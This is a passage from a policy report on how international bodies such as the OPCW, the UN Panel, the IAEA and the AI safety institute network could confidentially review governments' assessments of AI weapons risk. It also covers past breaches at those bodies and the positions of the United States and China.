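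Other pages may draw on intelligence and defence work, such as reports on which groups want these weapons and how State A found out. Those secrets usually belong to a different agency from the one that ran the tests. Some may come from an ally, and State A would need that ally's permission to share them.

The remaining secrets belong to companies. Government testers who examine a developer's model learn how its safeguards work and where they fail, and the developer probably expects the results to stay with that government. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can fix a weakness, and the secret then loses most of its value. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in them stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the model.

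### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The OPCW has the most detailed secrecy rules of any candidate, because its inspectors enter military sites and private chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the basic duties and binds all 193 members. A longer policy, which the member states last revised in November 2017, gives the details (OPCW 2017).

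A government that supplies information to the OPCW decides whether it is confidential and, if so, classifies it as restricted, protected or highly protected, according to how much damage a leak would do. OPCW staff cannot lower the level without that government's written consent, so State A could mark its chemical annex "highly protected" and rely on it staying at that level.

OPCW staff may see a confidential document only if their work requires it, and for the highest level of confidentiality they need written permission each time. The OPCW records who opened a file and when. Copying a highly protected paper normally requires the consent of a second, senior official, and staff number the copies. They also file papers on chemical plants under codes, so a thief could not easily tell which plant a paper described.

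Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts throughout their employment and for five years afterwards. The treaty's own ban on disclosure has no end date. State A would get at least 30 days' notice before an employee gained access to information about it. This would give it time to object, but the annex does not give it a veto.

Most reviewers of an AI assessment would be outside experts. The policy lets the Director-General give outsiders access if the task is integral to carrying out the treaty. The OPCW must tell the government concerned, and the expert must sign a secrecy agreement and may see only what the task requires. So the OPCW could give AI testers access to State A's chemical annex if its members had first made such reviews part of its work.

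If State A alleged a leak, the Director-General would have to investigate. He or she can discipline staff and, in a serious case, lift a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. Former staff face lighter penalties: a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of some financial benefits.

A government that rejects the result of an investigation can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people, four from each of the treaty's five regions. Its members try to mediate first. If that fails, they write a report, which is binding only if two governments in dispute have agreed beforehand to accept a ruling. The commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

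State A's lawyers might miss that the OPCW routinely gives every member the declarations that others submit about their chemicals and plants. The rules are meant to protect secrets while letting members check on one another, and the policy describes this access as an "unquestionable need to know". Telling 193 governments how many tonnes a factory makes does little harm, but giving them graded plans for making a poison would be dangerous. A decision to review AI assessments would have to explicitly exclude them from this sharing. Otherwise a rival could argue that it needed the annex to check State A's compliance.

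Companies would get less protection than governments. Under the treaty annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and only governments and the organisation itself can be parties to a dispute before the commission. If a reviewer revealed a weakness in a developer's safeguards, the developer would have to persuade its government to complain and could not claim compensation from the OPCW.

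### The UN Panel and the biological treaty's support unit

*Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007), issued by then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, sets out the UN's general rules in four pages. Its principle is that the organisation's work should be open unless there is a reason for secrecy. The rules set two levels of classification, confidential and strictly confidential. Each office must register classified papers, lock them up, list the staff who may handle them and send them only in sealed envelopes or over protected connections.

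These rules don't require security vetting or notice to a government before someone reads its papers, and they set no penalties for leaks, although the UN can discipline its staff under other rules. Papers marked "confidential" that reach the UN archives automatically lose that status after 20 years, while "strictly confidential" ones are reviewed then. That is a short time to protect advice on growing a pathogen, though it is ample for a weakness in a chatbot.

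Resolution 79/325 contains no secrecy rules for the UN Panel. The Panel's 40 members are not UN staff, but UN regulations require experts on mission to be discreet about what they learn. Under the 2007 rules, the head of a department may impose stricter controls, and a legal promise to an outside party takes priority over the general rules. The UN could therefore sign an agreement with State A on vetting and access without a new resolution. A UN-linked body can also write its own version of the rules, as the climate treaty's secretariat did in *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (UNFCCC, 2012). But the Panel's secretariat comes from seven parts of the UN, so somebody would first have to decide which part would store the annex and be responsible for it.

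The BWC's Implementation Support Unit works inside the UN's disarmament office, under the same general rules. It mainly holds the yearly confidence-building forms, which any member state may read and some members also publish. Its four staff could keep State A's biology chapter in a safe, but the unit has no vetted reviewers to assess it. The protocol that BWC members abandoned in 2001 would have included an article and an annex on confidentiality.

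### The Network and a new secretariat

The Network's institutes have shared results freely because little of the material was secret. In their first joint exercise they exchanged code and transcripts from public tests, and in 2025 they used open-weight models for the hacking puzzles.

Governments would share a secret annex under bilateral agreements, such as those the United States signed with Japan and the European Union in 2007. A government that receives a secret this way normally may not pass it to a third without the owner's consent. If State A sent its annex to Britain's AISI, the institute would have to ask State A before showing it to colleagues in Singapore or Kenya. Among ten members there are 45 pairs, and not every pair has an agreement.

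Where agreements exist, they protect files better than anything the OPCW can offer, because the recipient's own criminal law applies. An official in London who leaked State A's annex could go to prison. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have also exchanged intelligence for decades and could probably already review one another's most secret pages, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the result.

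The founders of a new secretariat would have to write their own confidentiality rules, and the members of WAICO, which is not yet in operation, probably would too. They could do this early, as the OPCW's founders did when they had a draft policy in June 1995, almost two years before the treaty took effect. The founders of an AI body could copy most of that policy, but leave out the routine sharing among members and let companies claim compensation. The new body would have no record of keeping secrets, so State A might well send only its open pages for the first few years.

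The entries below are a rough assessment of each candidate against the three kinds of secret. They are inferences from the rules above, because none of these bodies has yet held such a file.

| Host | Details useful to a weapon-maker | Intelligence and defence information | Company information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Good for chemistry, if members block routine sharing | Poor, because rival governments' citizens work there | Long practice with chemical firms, but no compensation |
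| UN Panel | Poor without a special agreement | Poor | Fair, if the company agrees to the terms |
| BWC support unit | Storage only | Poor | No practice |
| The Network | Good between governments with secrecy agreements | Good among close allies, weak elsewhere | Good where the company already works with the institute |
| New secretariat | Depends on its founders | Poor at first | Could be the best, if founders accept liability |

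### Breaches at international bodies

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in the car park of a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. Their hired car had equipment for breaking into wireless networks in the boot. A day earlier the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and its inspectors were about to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Douma in Syria.

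In April 2018 the Netherlands immediately expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to hack into the OPCW's network. It made the case public that October, on the same day the United States charged them, and the European Union sanctioned them in July 2020. Russia denied wrongdoing. The host country's security service stopped the attempt, and the OPCW's registers and numbered copies had little to do with it, so where a review body keeps its files may matter as much as its rules.

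The OPCW's worst known leak came from people it had trusted. In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment of the Douma attack that contradicted part of the official report appeared online. Investigators concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. The inspectors' supporters regard them as whistleblowers, but Director-General Arias rejected that description. Because both had already left, only the lighter penalties for former staff were available unless the Director-General lifted their immunity.

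Reviewers of State A's file could have a similar dispute. An expert who thinks the published review is wrong and has no proper way to say so has a motive to leak. Giving reviewers the right to publish a dissent is therefore partly a way to prevent leaks.

In July 2019 outside hackers entered servers at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw in Microsoft software that Microsoft had released a fix for months earlier. An internal document listed 42 servers as compromised. The UN asked staff to change their passwords but did not tell most of them why. The breach became public only in January 2020, when The New Humanitarian and the Associated Press reported it. The UN never publicly named a culprit. Because of its legal immunity, it had no duty under national law to tell people whose data the hackers might have taken.

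The BWC's support unit works in Geneva, so State A would notice that case. The OPCW's Director-General must inform the Executive Council once there is a plausible case that a breach has harmed a member. The UN's 2007 rules do not require anyone to tell a government that its papers may have leaked. State A should demand that any host give such a warning by a fixed deadline, because a company needs to know at once that attackers may have learned of a hole in its safeguards.

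Even a list of experts' names is worth protecting. In November 2012, hackers stole the contact details of more than a hundred experts from an old IAEA server and published them.

### How the IAEA reviews nuclear security by invitation

Governments already let foreigners examine something at least as sensitive as AI tests. Since 1996 the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service has sent teams to look at how countries guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The hundredth mission was in Zambia in 2023, and by then 60 countries had received one, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. At least four more followed in 2024, in Romania, Rwanda, Zimbabwe and Japan (IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025)). Hosts have included Britain and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

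The government under review has a say at every stage. It requests the mission and agrees with the IAEA on the subjects to be covered. The IAEA chooses a leader and a team of experts from member states, consults the host government, and sends it the team's details for formal approval. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the whole process usually takes nine to twelve months, including a visit of about ten working days.

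An American led the fourth mission to Romania, in 2024, with experts from eight countries. The team met officials from the defence ministry and the intelligence service, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*.

The host country also decides which secrets the team sees. Team members sign a promise of confidentiality to the IAEA, and the country may ask them to sign another. Before they leave, they destroy or return their sensitive notes. The final report exists in two copies, one for the country and one for the IAEA, which classes it as highly confidential and may not show it to anybody else without the country's permission. The public gets a press release. If the country agrees, the IAEA adds the country's good practices to a database of more than 500, which only officials named by their governments can open.

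This degree of secrecy limits what a team can find. Protection at a nuclear site is designed around a secret description of the attackers it must withstand, called the design basis threat. The IAEA warns in the guidelines that a team may lack the time or access to use such information, and so be unable to judge whether the protection would work. The team instead reviews how the country checks its own protection. Reviewers of State A's file would face the same limit if they could not see the intelligence pages. They could judge how the government reached its view of who might misuse AI, but not whether that view was right.

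The IAEA's arrangement suits advisory reviews because the host country is the one that needs the answer. A review of AI assessments is also meant to help other governments decide whether to believe State A, and they would learn almost nothing from a press release. Reviewers could conduct the visit as the IAEA does, but with State A agreeing in advance that every participating government would receive one page of findings.

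### Four ways to show State A's annex

Suppose State A gave 100 untrained people an AI model and another 100 only the internet, and asked both groups to write a plan for a step in making a biological weapon. Graders passed ten plans from the AI group and eight from the other. State A concludes that the models give "little uplift". The way State A shows reviewers the annex determines what they can say about that conclusion.

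With an open summary, reviewers read only what State A is willing to publish. If the summary includes the numbers above, they can still make a serious criticism without seeing any secrets. The measured difference is two percentage points, but because the groups are so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about six points lower to about ten points higher. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI raises the success rate from 8 per cent to around 18 per cent, an increase few ministers would call small.

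Reviewers could no longer tell whether the graders had marked the plans correctly or whether the testers had set up the model well. If State A published only the words "little uplift", they could say nothing useful. The template should therefore require the size of each group, the number of successes, the limits on computing power and the state of the safeguards, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

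In a **redacted annex**, State A blacks out the questions, the models' answers and the companies' names but leaves the scores, settings and logs. Reviewers could recount the results and could find that testers had stopped a model too early, or that software faults had spoiled many attempts, as happened in the Network's hacking tests. But they could not say whether a plan the graders failed would have worked, because they could not read it.

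Reviewers could not tell whether a redaction hid a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. The host could ask the state being reviewed to give a reason for each redaction and to let one person whom both sides trust compare the redacted and full versions. That person would need to know the subject well enough to recognise a false reason.

Reviewers could read the annex in a guarded room at State A's own facility and leave their notes behind. The OPCW already has a similar arrangement, in which a chemical plant can keep sensitive plans and photographs locked up on site and inspectors read them during a visit. The reviewers could check the grading without reading everything. If one transcript in ten contained a marking error, a random sample of 30 would include at least one such error about 96 per cent of the time. The reviewers would have to draw the sample themselves, since State A could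 otherwise offer them its best 30.

The reviewers could no longer say that the record was complete, because State A would decide which documents they saw. They would also have no evidence if State A later disputed their account, and they could not compare its annex with another country's. A digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a document, would help a little. The code changes if anyone alters a single character, but it reveals nothing about the contents. If State A gave the host the fingerprint of its annex, a later team could confirm that it was reading the same text.

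One option is for three of the eight reviewers to get security clearances and read the whole annex, perhaps including the intelligence pages, while the other five work from what the three can tell them. This could give the three access to the most secret material. But governments mostly clear their own citizens and those of close allies, so State A would in effect choose the three. If they were a virologist, a network security specialist and an AI tester, nobody with clearance could check the nuclear chapter.

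The eight could no longer state a joint conclusion about the annex and could only report what three colleagues believed. If those three split two to one, the rest could not tell who was right. The public would be even worse off, because a reviewer who disagreed with State A could not explain why.

A sensible host would combine these methods. State A would publish the numbers, a few reviewers acceptable to both sides would read the transcripts in State A, and their report would list any material they had not been allowed to see. The reviewers could mark each of State A's conclusions as "supported", "not supported" or "unable to judge", using the last whenever State A had withheld the evidence behind it. State A could then withhold any page, but the reviewers would not endorse conclusions that depended on it.

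### Whether sharing adds more danger than secrecy hides

Many people in government would rather keep these files in-house. An assessment collects the most dangerous answers that skilled testers could get from many models, along with the methods that defeated the safeguards. Each extra copy adds risk. If, for illustration, every government holding a copy had an independent one per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 3 per cent with three holders, 26 per cent with 30 and 86 per cent with 193.

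Leaks would also damage the assessments, because testers who expect their notes to circulate will write less in them, and companies may stop giving governments early access to models.

The opposing view is that a government with a weak trial has the most reason to classify it. Outsiders have already found the kinds of mistake that secrecy would hide. The institutes found Singapore's wrong mathematics score by comparing their work, and readers can tell from CAISI's published method that its biology test ignored correctness. The OPCW's policy bars members from using confidentiality to hide a breach of the treaty, but someone still has to read the document to know whether a member has done so.

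Each view is right about part of the files. The figures that expose a weak trial, such as group sizes, are mostly harmless. Governments could publish them now, and one that withholds its group sizes on security grounds deserves suspicion. The case for secrecy is strongest for the models' best answers, which are dangerous, but only a few specialists need to see those, to check the grading.

Details of weaknesses in safeguards are harder to share safely, because reviewers need to know how testers got past the safeguards, and an attacker could use the same information. Software researchers commonly give a company a set period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. State A could withhold the pages describing a weakness for the same period. This would work for models on a company's servers but not for open-weight models, because the company can't fix copies that people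 have already downloaded.

Even a host friendly to State A would probably see only that state's own summary of its intelligence on who is seeking these weapons. The reviewers would have to accept the summary as an assumption and state in their report that any conclusion about the overall danger depends on it.

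## Which states would have to take part

Participation by the United States and China would matter most because their companies build most of the leading AI models. Neither government has publicly offered to let outsiders examine its weapons-risk assessments, and even a host that protected secret files perfectly might not receive theirs. Some people conclude that a review without both countries would cover too little to be worthwhile. Others would start with a smaller group of willing governments, whose methods could become the standard for countries that join later.

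### Members, absentees and objectors

Governments have already joined, avoided or opposed the candidate hosts, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI assessments.

| | UN Panel | The Network | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted against appointing the members; two Americans serve | Member | Member; helped fund the AI working group | Member; objects to parts of the draft agreement |
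| China | Voted for the members; two Chinese experts serve | Outside | Member; hosted the AI working group in Shanghai | Member |
| EU countries | Support it | France and the EU itself belong | All are members | All are members |
| Britain | Supports it | Coordinator | Member | Member |
| Russia | Voted for the members; one Russian expert serves | Outside | Member; opposed the power to name attackers | Member; insists on consensus |
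| Israel | Welcomed it; one Israeli expert serves | Outside | Signed, never ratified | Never signed |

The United States and China are both parties to the two weapons treaties. Of these two countries, only the United States belongs to the Network and only China belongs to WAICO. The founders of a new secretariat could invite both. The two treaties have the best membership for this purpose, but neither covers nuclear weapons or most cyberattacks.

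Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the CWC. North Korea has joined the BWC, and Egypt signed it in 1972 but has not ratified it. Egypt has long said it will not join the CWC while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel is the most important absentee for AI reviews because it has a substantial AI industry, including companies that publish open-weight models. Other governments could download and test those models, but neither treaty would give anyone grounds to ask for Israel's own assessment.

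### Why the United States voted against the UN Panel's members

The General Assembly created the Panel without a vote on 26 August 2025 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025). At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, so it could also have forced a vote on the Panel and opposed it.

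On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned against stifling technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* adds that the administration disliked the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel's members. Lovelace said the United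 States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

Some of these objections would be weaker against a weapons review. Keeping terrorists from making nerve agents has more to do with peace and security than most of what the Panel studies, and a host could publish how it chose its reviewers. The objection about authoritarian influence would be stronger, because reviewers would read American secrets as well as published research.

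Taken literally, that last objection would rule out every body that includes China or Russia. Yet the United States belongs to the OPCW with both countries, and it helped fund a working group that met in Shanghai. American officials may be more comfortable with a narrow task under a treaty the Senate has approved than with a broad new UN body. Lovelace also said that Washington would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI, a description that fits the Network better than any other candidate.

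In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN University, which employs the people who edit the UN Panel's reports, but not the OPCW or the IAEA. The United States completed its departure from the World Health Organization the same month. It is due to leave UNESCO, which helped screen the UN Panel's candidates, at the end of December.

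None of these withdrawals removes the United States from a candidate host, but they weaken the UN Panel's position in Washington and would complicate a joint unit that borrowed virologists from the World Health Organization. They also suggest that the present administration would be hard to recruit to a new organisation.

At the February meeting, Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed. China wanted help for countries with less AI capacity to be a "core issue". To attract both countries, a host would need strict published procedures and a budget for training.

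### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI again in 2026, and agreed to new safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This is the clearest official statement of common ground on the kind of misuse that national assessments cover, but it came only from the US.

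Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement, and the wording is almost identical. Both announcements describe the subject as AI's "risks and benefits", and neither mentions any kind of weapon.

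In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described something closer to expert review. He expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same report.

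Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He did not mention testing practices in the interview as reported by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but he did say that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

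The two governments also disagree about the forum. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States had told the UN in February that AI was not the UN's business. A host inside the UN would therefore fit Beijing's stated policy but contradict Washington's, while a host built on the Network would contradict Beijing's.

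### How outsiders read the talks

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, gives the most hopeful reading. It argues that governments with very different politics now worry about the same few dangers, including cyberattacks and AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and it finds wide agreement that somebody should test advanced models before release. The commentary promotes a proposal for a global compact on these risks, and some of its examples support the headline only weakly. It cites frameworks from a Shanghai laboratory and a company in the United Arab Emirates, which show what developers have promised but are poor evidence of what governments would let foreigners examine.

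Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the US-China dialogue on AI has no means of enforcement or verification and does not amount to arms control. She treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, like those Washington and Moscow adopted in the Cold War. An expert review could be a similar measure, since it could also work without penalties. But the states would have to show one another their evidence, which the present dialogue doesn't require.

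Chow reports that former American officials favour the talks because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may discourage such openness, since a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to say less. American officials would probably react the same way if a Chinese general gave that reason for joining a review.

So the evidence for shared concern is reasonably good. It says little about whether either government would accept outside judgement of its own tests.

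### Would they send a file?

The American framework for testing models before release is a discouraging sign. Trump's order of June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models. According to GCSP's commentary, the order centres on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the resulting framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If the government won't describe its testing arrangements to its own public, it seems unlikely to send the results abroad.

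States sometimes let outside reviewers see what they keep from the public. In 2013 an IAEA team examined security at a research reactor run by NIST, the agency that now houses the American AI testing centre. The United States has also accepted foreign inspection of its chemical plants, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. American officials would probably want similar exemptions for an AI review. If they took part at all, they might begin by submitting an assessment of a foreign open-weight model, such as the one on GLM-5.2, because it exposes no American company's secrets.

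China has a comparable record. It invited an IAEA team to review its nuclear security in 2017. In 2021 it rejected the World Health Organization's plan for a second stage of research into the origins of Covid-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China seems more willing to accept advice it has requested than an inquiry that might assign blame. The public evidence on AI concerns rules for developers. GCSP's commentary describes a national standards framework with a separate tier for the most advanced systems, and a laboratory framework that requires tests of extreme risks before release. Neither shows what the Chinese government has concluded about weapons.

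The European Union is in a stronger legal position, because its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission therefore has a legal right to information that American officials get only if companies agree. However, the law protects companies' confidential information, and national security remains the responsibility of each EU country. An EU file might cover company testing thoroughly but contain no intelligence unless France, Germany and others added their own. The EU is not a party to either weapons treaty, so its members would have to submit the chemical and biological chapters themselves.

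Britain is probably the likeliest volunteer, since AISI already publishes more about its tests than most of its counterparts. But AISI leaves out the high-risk details, and some of its best evidence comes from American companies that give it early access to their models. Britain might need those companies' consent, and would certainly want the US government's goodwill, before it shared the unpublished material with foreign reviewers.

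### Starting without one of them

How much a review would lose depends on which country is missing. Suppose the residents of State A mainly use six advanced models: three American ones that run on the companies' servers, two Chinese open-weight models and one French open-weight model. State A has tested all six and submits its assessment for review.

For models already on the market, the review would suffer more if the United States stayed out than if China did. The reviewers could download both Chinese models without China's participation and ask one of the institutes to repeat a doubtful test. If the United States stayed out, they could repeat tests on the American models only with the companies' permission, and would otherwise have to rely on State A's records.

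If China did not take part, outsiders could not learn about unreleased Chinese models, and reviewers would criticise Chinese products with no Chinese expert present. Governments that already belong to WAICO might see the review as a Western campaign against cheap Chinese software. Inviting Chinese scientists as individual reviewers would help a little, even if their government submitted nothing.

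Small groups have set worldwide standards before. The Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its rules against money laundering. China joined in 2007. The group had unusual leverage because its founders included the United States and most of the main financial centres, and banks elsewhere needed to do business with them.

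The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the limits of an agreement that the states with the weapons don't join. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Although supporters can say that it has increased the stigma attached to the weapons, it has not opened any arsenal to inspection.

A group without the United States and China would resemble the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, unless its members controlled something that outsiders wanted. The EU might provide that incentive. If its regulators accepted a favourably reviewed test as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, American and Chinese companies would have a reason to cooperate whatever their governments thought. Companies would also have more at stake in each review and would fight harder over its wording.

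A small group could start soon, because Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Singapore already test models together and could agree on a template next year. Including a country from outside the Network, perhaps Brazil or India, would make the result look less like the members' private standard. The founders would have to keep the template open to revision, since China is unlikely to adopt rules that others wrote and it cannot change.

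### Consensus, voting and the outvoted state

A government with much to lose will join more readily if it can block a report that harms it. A consensus rule lets it do that, but also lets every other member block reports. If each of 30 member states had an independent one in twenty chance of objecting to any given report, only about 21 per cent of reports would survive. With ten members, about 60 per cent would. Real governments often stay silent out of courtesy, and they also object in groups, so the true figures would differ, but fewer reports would still survive in a larger body.

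With a two-thirds rule, 20 of the 30 members could adopt a finding about State A even if State A objected, but State A could then ignore it. The United States and China have both rejected international rulings. In 1985 the United States walked out of a case that Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice, and it rejected the judgment the following year. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the ruling in 2016. Neither left the UN or gave up its other treaties as a result. A member that ignored a review's finding and stopped submitting files would do more harm than a government that rejects a court judgment, because the review depends on files that only the state can supply.

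Some organisations guarantee leading states a seat without giving them a veto. At the IAEA, the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the United States and China, are assured of seats on the governing board, which decides by vote.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes the United States and Russia, makes its political decisions by consensus. Yet since 1991, any member backed by nine others has been able to send independent experts to report on human rights in another member state without that state's consent. In July 2022, 38 governments used this procedure to have experts examine human rights inside Russia. Russia refused to cooperate but could not stop the report, and it remained a member.

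An AI review could divide its decisions in a similar way. Members could adopt the template by consensus, which would assure Washington and Beijing that nobody could impose a test method or disclosure rule on them. Each member could then submit as much as it chose, and the reviewers would publish their conclusions without a vote of the members. A government that disliked the result could publish a reply or leave, but it could not suppress the report. The hardest negotiation would be over the template, since a government that expected criticism would try to write exemptions for itself into it.
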